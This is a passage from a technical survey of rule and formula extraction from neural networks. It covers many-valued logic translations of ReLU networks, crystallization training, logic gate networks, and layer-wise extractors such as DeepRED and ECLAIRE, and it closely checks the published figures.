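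(¬(0.82y ⊕ 0.85) ⊕ 0.37x) ⊙ ¬(0.82y ⊙ 0.85).

### Does a formula full of constants explain anything?

This last formula is exact but hardly explains the unit. All three of the unit's original numbers are still in it (0.15 has become its negation, 0.85), and two of them now appear twice. Someone who can't make sense of σ(0.37x − 0.82y + 0.15) won't understand the formula any better, and may understand it less, because the weighted sum at least shows that x raises the output and y lowers it. The connectives carry out truncated addition, as they do in a roundabout way in the formula for the average of x and y, and no longer express a condition that anyone would state in words.

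The existence of a formula also doesn't show whether a network has learned a sensible rule or memorized noise, because every ReLU network whose inputs and output stay between 0 and 1 has one when real constants are allowed. Towell and Shavlik faced a milder version of this problem in 1993, when some of their extracted rules still contained numerical weights. They could drop the small weights, but an exact method has to keep every one.

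Some formulas with constants are still readable. The formula for σ(x₁/√2 − 2x₂) has only one unusual constant, and rounding it to 1 gives x₁ ⊙ ¬(x₂ ⊕ x₂), which is easier to understand. This rounding introduces an error of up to 0.29, reached when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Exact formulas are also useful even if nobody reads them, because they obey fixed laws that a program can use to manipulate them, for instance to show that part of a network has no effect.

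### Sigmoid units and step units

No formula in any of the three logics, whatever constants it uses, matches a sigmoid unit on inputs from 0 to 1 unless the unit ignores its inputs. By McNaughton's theorem, a formula of plain Łukasiewicz logic computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and multiplying by a constant keeps those pieces linear. A sigmoid curve has no linear segment. The same argument applies to tanh and every other curved activation function.

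No formula of plain Łukasiewicz logic can exactly represent a threshold unit, because the unit's output jumps and every such formula defines a continuous function. Adding operators for division and real constants doesn't help, because they are continuous too.

Straight pieces can approximate a sigmoid to any accuracy. For example, 49 pieces of equal length between −7 and 7, with a constant on either side, keep the error below 0.001. They cannot approximate a jump this closely, because every continuous function is wrong by at least about 0.5 somewhere near it. A steeper clipped unit only narrows the region of large error, and it needs larger weights.

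Both obstacles disappear if the inputs take only finitely many values. A threshold unit whose inputs are 0 or 1 has an ordinary Boolean formula. A sigmoid unit with such inputs also has an exact formula in the logic with real constants, because a piecewise linear function can pass through any finite set of points. For example, if a sigmoid unit with one input outputs 0.18 for 0 and 0.38 for 1, then 0.18 ⊕ 0.20x matches it, given enough decimal places. With 20 binary inputs, though, the formula may have to fit more than a million values.

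### Deep networks and shallow networks

In a whole network, substitution multiplies the lengths of the units' formulas, so the length of the resulting formula depends on how the network's calculation is arranged. Zhang and Bölcskei demonstrate this with a sawtooth function.

Applying the hat function s times in a row gives a sawtooth curve with 2ˢ straight pieces, each with slope 2ˢ or −2ˢ. A deep network can compute this curve by stacking s copies of the small hat network. The formula for each copy contains its input four times, so each added copy quadruples the length of the whole formula, which is exactly 4ˢ for s copies.

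A shallow network with one hidden layer can compute the same curve. After conversion it has 2ˢ hidden clipped units, σ(2ˢx), σ(2ˢx − 1), σ(2ˢx − 2) and so on, which the output unit alternately adds and subtracts. Now the hidden units have large weights and the output unit has many inputs, so both need long formulas, and substitution multiplies the two. Removing the hidden units from the output formula in the order listed gives these lengths:

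| s | Straight pieces | Occurrences of x, deep network | Occurrences of x, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 6,865 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 55 million |

The figures in the shallow column grow double-exponentially, so the number of digits roughly doubles with each step. Zhang and Bölcskei estimate that the length is on the order of 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. Their estimate is higher than the figures in the table because it uses the general upper bound, but it also grows double-exponentially.

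The two networks compute the same function, and both formulas are exact. The difference comes entirely from repeated structure that only the deep network has. Even the deep formula soon becomes unreadable. For s = 10, it contains x more than a million times, while the network has only 30 clipped units. As with Boolean formulas, most of the length comes from repeatedly writing out the same intermediate results.

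### Networks built for the test

Zhang and Bölcskei also compared their algorithm with the two older procedures on random formulas. They generated one-variable formulas of length 4 to 14, computed the function each one describes, and had every method find a formula for it. They ran their own algorithm on both a deep and a shallow network, and averaged over 500 runs for each length. The deep networks consistently gave the shortest formulas, which were almost as short as the originals.

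They repeated the test with compositions, inserting up to five random formulas of length 2 or 3 into one another, again with 500 runs per point. The lengths grew exponentially with the number of formulas for every method compared, but most slowly for theirs. In a third test the formulas had three variables, which the older procedures could not handle, and the extracted formulas were again almost as long as the originals.

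Zhang and Bölcskei didn't train any of these networks. They built each deep network from the random formula itself, by turning its connectives into small ReLU networks and joining them. An algorithm that reads such a network unit by unit should recover something close to the original formula. The tests therefore confirm that the algorithm works and that a network can carry a formula's structure, but they don't show that training produces networks with such structure. Zhang and Bölcskei write that their algorithm can preserve algebraic structure in the training data when applied to a trained network, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

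*Cellular Automata, Many-Valued Logic, and Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) is about learning the rules of cellular automata from data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state at the same time, following one rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbors. If there are two states, the rule is a Boolean function. For more states, the paper spaces them evenly from 0 to 1. A network that has learned the rule from recordings of the automaton would then yield a formula for it. The paper does not train such a network. It assumes that training has succeeded on every combination of neighboring states, and its example networks are constructed by hand.

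One of its examples has four states, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and a rule that depends only on the cell itself. The rule sends the two middle states to 1 and the other two to 0. The straight lines joining these points have slopes of 3, 0 and −3, so plain Łukasiewicz logic is enough. The formula is the smaller of x ⊕ x ⊕ x and ¬x ⊕ ¬x ⊕ ¬x. (The paper prints the second part as x ⊙ x ⊙ x, which wrongly gives 0 for the state ⅓.) If the rule instead leaves ⅓ unchanged, the line between ⅓ and ⅔ becomes 2x − ⅓, and the formula needs a division operator.

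A further example shows that even perfect training would not settle the formula. Each cell has three states, 0, ½ and 1, and the rule looks at two cells, x and y. The new state is 1 if both are ½ and 0 in the other eight cases. Zhang and Bölcskei give two networks that follow this rule without error. The first yields the minimum of

x ⊕ x, ¬x ⊕ ¬x, y ⊕ y and ¬y ⊕ ¬y.

In the second, y and ¬y each appear three times instead of twice. The two formulas agree on all nine combinations of states, but at x = 0.5 and y = 0.25 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.75. No such state exists in the automaton, so the data give no reason to prefer either formula. Zhang and Bölcskei consider all formulas that agree on the actual states equally faithful to the rule. Part of an exact formula may therefore describe only how the network happens to behave between its examples, rather than what it has learned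 from them.

### When two networks compute the same function

Different networks can also agree on every input, including in the gaps. Reordering the units of a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei proved in 2021 that, for networks with tanh units, all such coincidences come from reordering units and reversing signs. ReLU networks have more, some involving several layers at once. For instance, ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) are equal for every x, though the first has two hidden layers and the second has one.

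In 2026, Zhang and Bölcskei used the extracted formulas to account for all these cases. Their theorem applies to networks that are non-degenerate, which means that

- every hidden unit is on for some input;
- every hidden unit is off for some input;
- no two units in the same layer do the same thing;
- every hidden unit has at least one outgoing weight other than 0.

These conditions exclude only networks that can be shrunk in an obvious way. For example, a unit that is never off adds no bend to the function, so its neighbors can absorb it. Two non-degenerate networks with integer weights and biases compute the same function on inputs from 0 to 1 exactly when one network's extracted formula can be rewritten as the other's in finitely many steps using the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic.

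Applying an axiom never changes a formula's values. Conversely, C. C. Chang proved in the late 1950s that any two Łukasiewicz formulas with the same values everywhere can be transformed into each other using the axioms. Extraction extends this result to networks. Zhang and Bölcskei compare their approach with Claude Shannon's 1938 work, which treated switching circuits as Boolean formulas and reduced comparing circuits to algebra.

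One example is max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two inputs. One network computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and another as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The algorithm extracts a different formula from each network, and five steps turn the first formula into the second.

| Formula | Law used to reach it |
|---|---|
| x₂ ⊕ (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) | extracted from the first network |
| (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) ⊕ x₂ | the order in an OR does not matter |
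| (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁ | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y equals (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x |
| (¬¬x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁ | ¬¬x equals x |
| ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁) ⊕ x₁ | ¬(x ⊕ y) equals ¬x ⊙ ¬y |
| x₁ ⊕ ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁) | the order in an OR does not matter |

The axioms can also simplify a network. In another example, the extracted formula is (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)). Regrouping the second half pairs x with ¬x, and x ⊙ ¬x is always 0, so the whole half is 0. The formula reduces to x ⊙ y, and a single unit can replace the network.

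The theorem extends to rational and real weights, with more axioms for the additional operators. For real weights, rescaling the inputs and output also removes the restriction to values from 0 to 1, so the theorem covers non-degenerate ReLU networks with any weights, over any bounded range of inputs.

A further version compares networks only on a grid of evenly spaced input values, like the numbers a computer can store in a few binary digits. Because networks have to agree on fewer inputs, more of them count as equivalent, and the logic needs additional axioms to prove the new equivalences. In the coarsest case, the inputs are only 0 and 1, and the additional axiom is x ⊕ x = x, which makes the logic Boolean. The two formulas for XOR, (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (¬x ⊙ y) and (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y), are equivalent on this grid but not once the value ½ is added.

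The theorem guarantees that a chain of steps exists but does not show how to find it. For Boolean formulas, a chain can be found systematically by rewriting both formulas into the full DNF, which lists every true row of the truth table, and then following one chain to the DNF and the other in reverse. Zhang and Bölcskei know of no comparable rewriting procedure for formulas with intermediate values. A program that tried all possible chains in turn would eventually find one if the networks agree, but this is impractical.

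### Keeping the units apart

The third step of the algorithm, which substitutes everything into one long formula, discards information. Zhang and Bölcskei show this with two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5):

- ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1), which has two units in its first hidden layer;
- ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2), which has one.

Both turn into an AND of six copies of x, and the two formulas differ only in where the brackets are. Grouping doesn't affect the value of an AND, so most readers would leave the brackets out, and could then no longer tell which network the formula came from.

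The 2026 version therefore stops after the second step. It keeps what Zhang and Bölcskei call a substitution graph, which has the same layers and connections as the clipped network and a short formula for each unit. Substituting along the connections still produces the long formula. A second algorithm can reconstruct a non-degenerate network exactly from its graph, including all its weights and biases.

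Proofs that two networks agree also need the graph, because some laws act on several layers at once. In the derivation for max(x₁, x₂), the second step rewrites a formula that spans a hidden unit and the output unit. Applying it requires merging the two layers into a single node, rewriting the node's formula, and splitting the node into layers again. The merged node computes max(x₁, x₂), which no single clipped unit can do, so the intermediate graphs do not correspond to networks. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that these three operations are enough for every derivation.

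Speaking of "the" formula of a network is therefore misleading, since even a single unit has several. For σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), the 2024 paper derives x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂) and the 2026 paper derives x₁ ⊙ ¬(¬x₃ ⊕ x₂), because the two remove the inputs in a different order. Both formulas are exact, so the difference between them reflects the authors' choices rather than a property of the unit.

Such choices can mislead a reader. The first formula for max(x₁, x₂) looks like a rule with x₂ as the normal case and x₁ as a fallback for when x₂ is low. The second formula reverses these roles. The function treats its two inputs alike, so neither reading describes how the output depends on them. A statement about the function must remain true however the formula is rewritten using the axioms, as "the output is never below x₁" does. The claim that a network starts from x₂ and adds any excess of x₁ over x₂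 is about how one particular network computes the function. It can be checked in the substitution graph, where each unit still has a separate formula.

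## Training networks so that their units can be read, 1997 to 2026

An exact formula extracted from a network depends on the network's weights, so some researchers change how the network is trained rather than how it is translated into formulas. KBANN, an early example, starts with units that represent named rules. Other methods start with random weights and restrict how training can change them.

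### Penalties on weights and activations

One way to make a network's units readable is to add a penalty to the error that training minimizes. Setiono and Liu penalized large weights, which let them remove unimportant connections.

In *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, Huynh instead penalizes hidden activations, with a penalty that compares every pair of training examples and grows when their activations are close together. Minimizing it pushes each activation away from the unit's average. Since a sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, most activations end up near 0 or 1, and an extractor often needs only two groups of activations per unit.

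Huynh extracted rules from networks trained with and without the penalty. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Data | Rules without penalty | Rules with penalty | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy waveforms | 70 | 42 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Yeast proteins | 91 | 75 | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Nursery applications | 192 | 137 | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| Splice junctions | 567 | 268 | 92.0% | 90.4% |

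On a fifth data set, accuracy fell as the penalty grew, and Huynh excluded that data set from the comparison. Even the shorter lists are too long for most readers. The waveforms and yeast data sets have continuous inputs, so their conditions are still inequalities between weighted sums. The penalty makes a unit's output easier to describe but leaves its weights as they are.

### Crystallization

Leandro restricts the weights to produce a network of clipped units with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and integer biases, since many such units can be read directly as an AND or an OR. Rounding an ordinary network after training does not work well. For example, a unit with three weights of 0.4 would lose all its inputs because each weight would round to 0.

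Leandro therefore moves the weights a little closer to integers after every training step. Let f be the fractional part of a weight's absolute value. The function Υₙ keeps the sign and the whole part and replaces f by

sinⁿ(πf/2).

With n = 2, the value Leandro used, a fraction below 0.5 moves down and a fraction above 0.5 moves up:

| Weight | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
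| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Between these steps, training can still move a weight back across the middle if that reduces the error. A larger n speeds up the process but leaves less opportunity for such corrections.

The training steps come from the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. Let e be the list of the network's errors on all examples, and let the matrix J contain the rate at which each error changes with each weight. The algorithm changes the weights by

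Δw = −(JᵀJ + μD)⁻¹ Jᵀe,

where D is the diagonal part of JᵀJ. If the errors changed at constant rates, μ = 0 would give the best possible step. They do not, so μ shortens the step. When a step reduces the error, the algorithm keeps it and divides μ by ten; otherwise it discards the step and multiplies μ by ten. Leandro applies Υ₂ to the weights that result.

The complete procedure is a search with many restarts:

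1. Train a small network from random weights. If it performs badly, start again, and after a fixed number of failures use a larger network.
2. Round all the weights. If this spoils the performance, go back to step 1.
3. Remove redundant connections with Optimal Brain Surgeon, an algorithm that deletes the weights whose removal increases the error least.

### Recovering known formulas

Leandro tested the procedure on truth tables generated from Łukasiewicz formulas. One formula had six variables with four truth values each, which gives 4,096 rows:

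(x₄ ⊙ x₅ → x₆) ⊙ (x₁ ⊙ x₅ → x₂) ⊙ (x₁ ⊙ x₂ → x₃) ⊙ (x₆ → x₄).

The trained network matched every row. Three of its hidden units computed x₆ ⊙ ¬x₄, x₄ ⊙ x₅ ⊙ ¬x₆ and x₁ ⊙ x₂ ⊙ ¬x₃, the negations of three of the implications. A fourth computed the remaining implication as ¬x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ ¬x₅. The output unit took the AND of the fourth unit and the negations of the other three, so substituting the hidden units' formulas into the output unit's formula gives back the original formula.

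When Leandro replaced the first ⊙ between implications with ⊕, the formula no longer fit in the three hidden layers that the program allowed. The closest network combined the two implications into (x₁ ⊙ x₄ ⊙ x₅) → (x₂ ⊕ x₆). This is equivalent to the original in Boolean logic, but in Łukasiewicz logic x₅ counts twice in the original and once in the replacement, which produced a mean error of 0.002 over the table.

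For six test formulas, the average computing time ranged from a few seconds to about seven minutes, and the program could only approximate the two that took longest. For min(x, y), different runs produced different networks that agreed on the whole table, so a successful run finds a formula equivalent to the one that generated the data, but not necessarily the same formula. Leandro also tried truth tables from two other many-valued logics and found the extracted rules very difficult to interpret.

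### Edible and poisonous mushrooms

The first real data described 8,124 mushroom samples, 4,208 edible and 3,916 poisonous. Turning their 22 attributes into yes-or-no inputs gave 111 variables. Leandro trained the network once to find which attributes mattered, then retrained on seven propositions, A1 to A7. To encourage readable units, Leandro also added a copy of each sample, halving every truth value and labeling the copy "poisonous". An AND of two or more half-true inputs is completely false, so conjunctions give the correct output for these copies.

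The simplest network gave the formula

(A2 ⊙ ¬A5 ⊙ A7) ⊕ (A2 ⊙ A4 ⊙ ¬A7),

where A2 means that the odor is almond, anise or absent, A4 that the ring is evanescent, A5 that the spore print is green, and A7 that the mushroom grows somewhere other than on waste ground. It misclassified 48 samples. A stricter stopping criterion gave a longer formula with 32 errors.

Leandro reports accuracies of 98.9 and 99.2 percent for the two formulas, which make 48 and 32 errors. These percentages are consistent with dividing the errors by 4,208, the number of edible mushrooms. Over all 8,124 samples, the accuracies are 99.4 and 99.6 percent. One version of the paper corrects the first figure to 99.41 percent but leaves the second at 99.2, which makes the more accurate formula look worse.

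That version also quotes the already known rule that a mushroom is edible if its odor is almond, anise or absent and its spore print is not green. This rule has only two conditions, A2 and ¬A5, so it is shorter than the simplest extracted formula, and it makes the same number of errors, 48.

Some networks classified every sample correctly but contained units that were neither an AND nor an OR, and such units became more frequent as Leandro demanded more accuracy. In one of these networks, Leandro labels three of the four units unrepresentable. All three are M-of-N conditions:

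| Unit | Meaning for inputs of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| First hidden unit | at least 4 of {¬A1, A2, ¬A3, A4, ¬A6} |
| Third hidden unit | at least 2 of {A1, A2, ¬A7} |
| Output unit | at least 2 of {first, not second, third} |

Leandro replaced each of these units with the best chain of ANDs and ORs, and the resulting formula made 40 errors where the network had made none. Writing the units as M-of-N conditions would have introduced no errors.

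The data did not require such units either. Leandro reports that another network, made of four ANDs joined by an OR, classifies every sample correctly. Its four rules have 20 conditions in total, and each contains both A2 and ¬A5, so together they are the known rule with extra conditions that exclude the last 48 mushrooms, all poisonous. Different runs reached the same accuracy, some with readable units and some with unreadable ones, so crystallization makes readable units possible but does not guarantee them.

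### Residual blocks

In 2026, Leandro returned to the method to make it work on deeper networks and larger data sets. Part of the earlier trouble came from the matrix D in the training step. When the weights are close to 0, the entries of D can also be close to 0, so μD hardly shortens the step. Leandro observed steps of length 47 from weights of length about 0.1. Replacing D with the identity matrix corrects this.

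The main addition is the residual connection, which the designers of deep image networks introduced to carry a layer's input past the layer. A residual block computes

h′ = σ(F(h) + h + b),

where h is the block's input, F an inner layer and b an integer bias. The merging unit receives two values, both with weight 1, so it computes F ⊕ h if b = 0, F ⊙ h if b = −1 and a constant otherwise. Leandro's theorem is that this holds whatever the weights in F are.

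The theorem depends on F staying between 0 and 1. Leandro describes F as a linear layer, and a linear layer with a negative weight can output values below 0. If F = −x₂ and the shortcut carries x₁, a bias of 0 gives σ(x₁ − x₂), which is x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂, not an OR of x₁ with another formula. The inner layer needs its own clipping to rule this out.

Even with clipping, a merging unit can be readable when its inputs are not. Suppose F is σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃), the unit that Leandro called unrepresentable in 2009, and the shortcut carries x₁. The merging unit is then "x₁ or F", but F is as hard to translate as before, so we still know very little about what the network computes. Each block also uses its input twice, once in F and once in the shortcut, so the formula can double in length with every block.

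### Three ways to reach whole numbers

Leandro compared three training strategies:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training (LM) with the corrected step and residual connections. It can end without having reached integers.
- Straight-through estimation (STE), which stores an ordinary decimal weight but computes with a rounded copy. The copy is 0 if the weight lies between −⅓ and ⅓, and otherwise 1 or −1. Training adjusts the stored weight as though the rounding were not there.
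- Proximal regularization, which first trains normally and then adds two penalties, one proportional to |w| and one to w²(1 − w²).

STE and proximal training always end with integer weights because their last step rounds them, but how they round affects the network. In STE, a stored weight of 0.4 counts as 1 during training. According to Leandro's text, the weight stays 1 at the end, but the printed algorithm rounds the stored 0.4 to the nearest integer, which is 0.

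The second proximal penalty has a local minimum only at 0, although Leandro also describes minima at −1 and 1. The penalty is 0 at w = 1 but −0.63 at w = 1.2, so it pushes weights past 1, and only the final clamping brings them back.

All three strategies use the function Υₙ near the end of training, with n rising from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. For large n this function rounds towards 0, not to the nearest integer as Leandro writes. With n = 4, only fractions above about 0.78 move up. A weight of 0.6 passed once through each of the four versions in turn becomes 0.65, 0.54, 0.10 and then almost 0. The schedule therefore tends to remove connections unless training counteracts this.

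### Six data sets

Leandro ran each strategy ten times on six data sets. The table gives mean accuracies on test data and, for LM, the number of runs that reached integers. STE and proximal training reached integers in all ten runs on every data set. The second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the larger class.

| Data | Larger class | LM | STE | Proximal | LM runs with integer weights |
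|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.0% | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 60.0% | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 50.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 67.1% | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 69.2% | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

Some entries in the second column differ from the "class balance" that Leandro reports, which for MONK-2 and breast cancer is the share of the smaller class. The MONK figures here come from counting all 432 possible inputs. Leandro reports 50.0 percent for mushrooms, but this version of the data has 12,374 samples, 4,250 more than the original. If the extra samples are all poisonous, like the half-true copies in the earlier work, the larger class makes up 66.0 percent, the same as the score of the proximal networks.

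In 12 of the 18 combinations, the mean accuracy is below the share of the larger class or less than one percentage point above it. Proximal training collapsed to a constant answer on five of the six data sets. On MONK-3 that answer was the smaller class, which makes up 47.2 percent of the data. A network with a constant answer has perfect integer weights but yields no useful formula, so the crystallization rate alone is a poor measure of success. The LM figure for breast cancer is for the network before rounding, because no run produced a formula.

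Residual connections helped LM reach integers. On the heart disease data, it succeeded in nine runs with them and in none without them. Even on artificial data, LM did not reliably recover a known formula exactly. It recovered x₁ ⊙ (x₃ → x₆) in one run out of ten and (x₄ → x₆) ⊙ (x₆ → x₂) in five. The 2009 program also recovered the second formula, but it restarted until it succeeded.

### The formula for MONK-3

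Leandro counts only one formula in the whole study as readable without approximation. It came from an LM run on MONK-3, took six training steps and was correct on 97.2 percent of the test data:

¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour).

Each input is a yes-or-no variable for a single shape or color, so the printed names are incomplete. The accuracy is consistent with the reading "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue".

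The formula gets the remaining 2.8 percent of the test cases wrong because it contains only the first clause of the true rule. The rule, published with the problem in 1991, has two clauses: the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal, or the jacket is green and the figure holds a sword. The second clause adds only the cases with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. The three remaining attributes have 3, 2 and 2 values, so there are 12 such cases, or 2.8 percent of the 432 possible inputs. Leandro attributes the errors to wrong labels, since the designers of the problem deliberately corrupted 5 percent of the training examples, but the test set contains all 432 inputs with correct labels.

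A learner could easily miss that clause, because about three of the 122 training examples would depend on it, while about six have wrong labels. But a reader who believed Leandro's explanation would think the formula was the complete rule.

We also learn little about residual networks from this formula. Both inputs of the merging unit have the same value y, and y ⊙ y equals y when y is 0 or 1, so the block has no effect. A single clipped unit, σ(1 − x₁ − x₂), computes the same formula.

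The heart disease formula, which adds up partly true signs of illness, is the second that is readable by Leandro's own criterion. It uses 5 of the 22 inputs, and all three of its active units are plain ANDs. Leandro reports that it identified 21 of 24 ill patients and was right in 85.0 percent of cases. That percentage fits 60 test patients, although the paper gives 61. The formula came from proximal training, but all ten proximal runs in the comparison scored exactly 60.0 percent, so it must come from another run. It is unknown how often proximal training produces such a formula.

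### Networks made of logic gates

Leandro's networks have numerical weights until the end of training, when rounding the weights can ruin the network. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) replaced units with weighted inputs by two-input logic gates. Training determines which of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables each gate computes. The wiring is random and stays fixed.

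Gradient-based training needs quantities that can change gradually, and neither a gate's output nor the choice of a gate does. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the two changes that make training possible:

1. Inputs may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each gate treats them as probabilities of independent events. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab.
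2. Each unit has 16 adjustable numbers, which a standard function called softmax converts into probabilities for the 16 gates. The unit outputs the average of all the gates' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

For example, with inputs 0.7 and 0.2, AND gives 0.14 and OR gives 0.76. A unit that assigns AND a probability of 0.9 and OR a probability of 0.1 outputs 0.9 · 0.14 + 0.1 · 0.76 = 0.202. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. By then, one gate has nearly all the probability in most units, so removing the others changes the network's output little. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this step reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

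The finished network handles only 0s and 1s, so every unit has an exact formula with at most two variables, and nobody has to extract it. The gates include XOR and its negation, which no single threshold unit can compute. In one trained network, these two were the most common gates in the last layer.

On the MONK problems, logic gate networks did much better than the crystallized ones:

| | MONK-1 | MONK-2 | MONK-3 |
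|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate network, mean accuracy | 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| Number of gates | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Ordinary neural network, mean accuracy | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Leandro's best strategy, mean accuracy | 60.0% | 70.4% | 71.4% |

Some of the logic gate networks scored above 97.2 percent on MONK-3, so they must have correctly classified at least one of the 12 cases that Leandro's formula misses. They therefore learned at least part of the second clause.

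Circuits for images are much larger. In the original design, random wiring made it hard to learn spatial patterns. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) therefore used small trees of gates and applied the same tree at every position in the image. They also started most gates as connections that pass on one input unchanged, which let them train networks with more than six layers. CIFAR-10, the harder data set in the table, consists of small color photographs in ten classes.

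| Data | Year | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2022 | 97.69% | 48,000 |
| MNIST | 2022 | 98.47% | 384,000 |
| MNIST | 2024 | 99.35% | 1.27 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 2022 | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 86.29% | 61 million |

Petersen and colleagues compare these circuits with ones that others obtained by translating trained networks. One such method turns each unit into a truth table and then into a DNF or a similar formula. It reached 70.75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 189 million gates, while a network trained as gates reached 71.01 percent with 3.08 million. Learning the circuit directly thus avoids most of the gates that translation adds, at least for this method. But training is slow. A network with 5 million gates took 90 hours on one graphics processor.

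These networks are designed for speed, and they are hard to read as a whole even though each gate is readable. One of the 2022 networks for CIFAR-10 has four layers of 12,000 gates. A gate in the last layer depends on at most 16 inputs, so its formula is short. But each of the ten classes has 1,200 such gates, and the network chooses the class whose gates output the most 1s. Explaining one answer would therefore require evaluating 12,000 formulas and comparing how many are true for each class. In the 2024 design, which has 23 layers, inputs can appear more than 8 million times in the formula for a single output gate.

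The trees also have the limits of read-once formulas. If each input enters a tree only once, the tree cannot compute the majority of three inputs, even with XOR gates. Some gate would have to combine one input with a single bit computed from the other two. The majority is the OR of those two when the first input is 1 and their AND when it is 0, and a single bit cannot determine both the OR and the AND. The network can still compute majorities by using the same inputs in several trees.

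Later work changes the connections between gates as well as the gates themselves. *LILogic Net*, which *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) cites, learns its connections to make the circuits more compact. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), a design that Yue and Jha published in 2024 learns the connections, the gates and the thresholds that turn continuous measurements into 0s and 1s. Learned thresholds give each input a definite meaning, such as "blood pressure above 140", while a random gate between two arbitrary pixels has no such meaning. But thresholds also discard the finer differences between measurements that Leandro wanted to keep.

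## Layer-by-layer extraction from deep networks, 2016 to 2026

Most networks are not trained to have readable weights, and many now have several hidden layers. For such networks, researchers mostly stopped deriving rules from the weights. Instead, they run the network on examples, record the output of every hidden unit, and learn rules that predict one layer's outputs from another's.

### DeepRED

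CRED, an algorithm that Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, already did this for a single hidden layer. Zilke extended it to any number of layers in an algorithm named DeepRED (2016), which learns its rules with the decision-tree program C4.5. For two hidden layers, it has four steps:

1. Learn a tree that predicts the network's answer from the outputs of the second hidden layer. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if unit 1 is above 0.6 and unit 3 is at most 0.2, then class A".
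2. Treat each condition in these rules, such as "unit 1 is above 0.6", as a yes-or-no question, and learn a tree that answers it from the first hidden layer.
3. Learn trees that answer the first layer's conditions from the inputs.
4. Substitute the rules into one another and delete those that are contradictory or redundant.

The result is an approximation for three reasons. The trees are fitted only to the recorded examples, so they can be wrong elsewhere. They compare one unit at a time with a threshold, whereas the next layer adds up its inputs, so no finite number of these comparisons covers every case, as with Thrun's rules for the robot arm. An error in one layer's rules also carries over into every rule that uses them.

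Substitution can also make the rule set grow very quickly. Suppose the layer below has two alternative rules for every condition, and each of those rules has two conditions. Substituting into a rule with two conditions then produces four rules, because either rule for the first condition can be combined with either rule for the second. Each of the four has four conditions, so the next substitution turns each into 16 rules.

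| Substitution steps | Rules after substitution | Conditions per rule | Total rules if conditions keep their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 21 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 16 | 85 |

One of Zilke's tests was the XOR of eight inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are true. Expressing it directly in terms of the inputs takes 128 rules with eight conditions each. Breaking it into seven two-input XORs and naming the result of each reduces this to 14 rules with two conditions each. Zilke reports that DeepRED successfully extracted rules from several deep networks, but some runs never finished because they needed too much memory or time.

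### ECLAIRE

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids the multiplication. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's final answer from that layer alone. For each of these rules, it then learns rules that predict directly from the inputs whether an example meets all of that rule's conditions at once. These replace the original rule, so if three rules need 10, 20 and 30 replacements, the result has 60 rules. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and combines their predictions by voting.

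ECLAIRE's running time grows only polynomially with the number of examples and the size of the network. But it doesn't produce a formula for any individual hidden unit. It uses the hidden layers to find useful conditions on the inputs, and the final rules don't include any hidden units.

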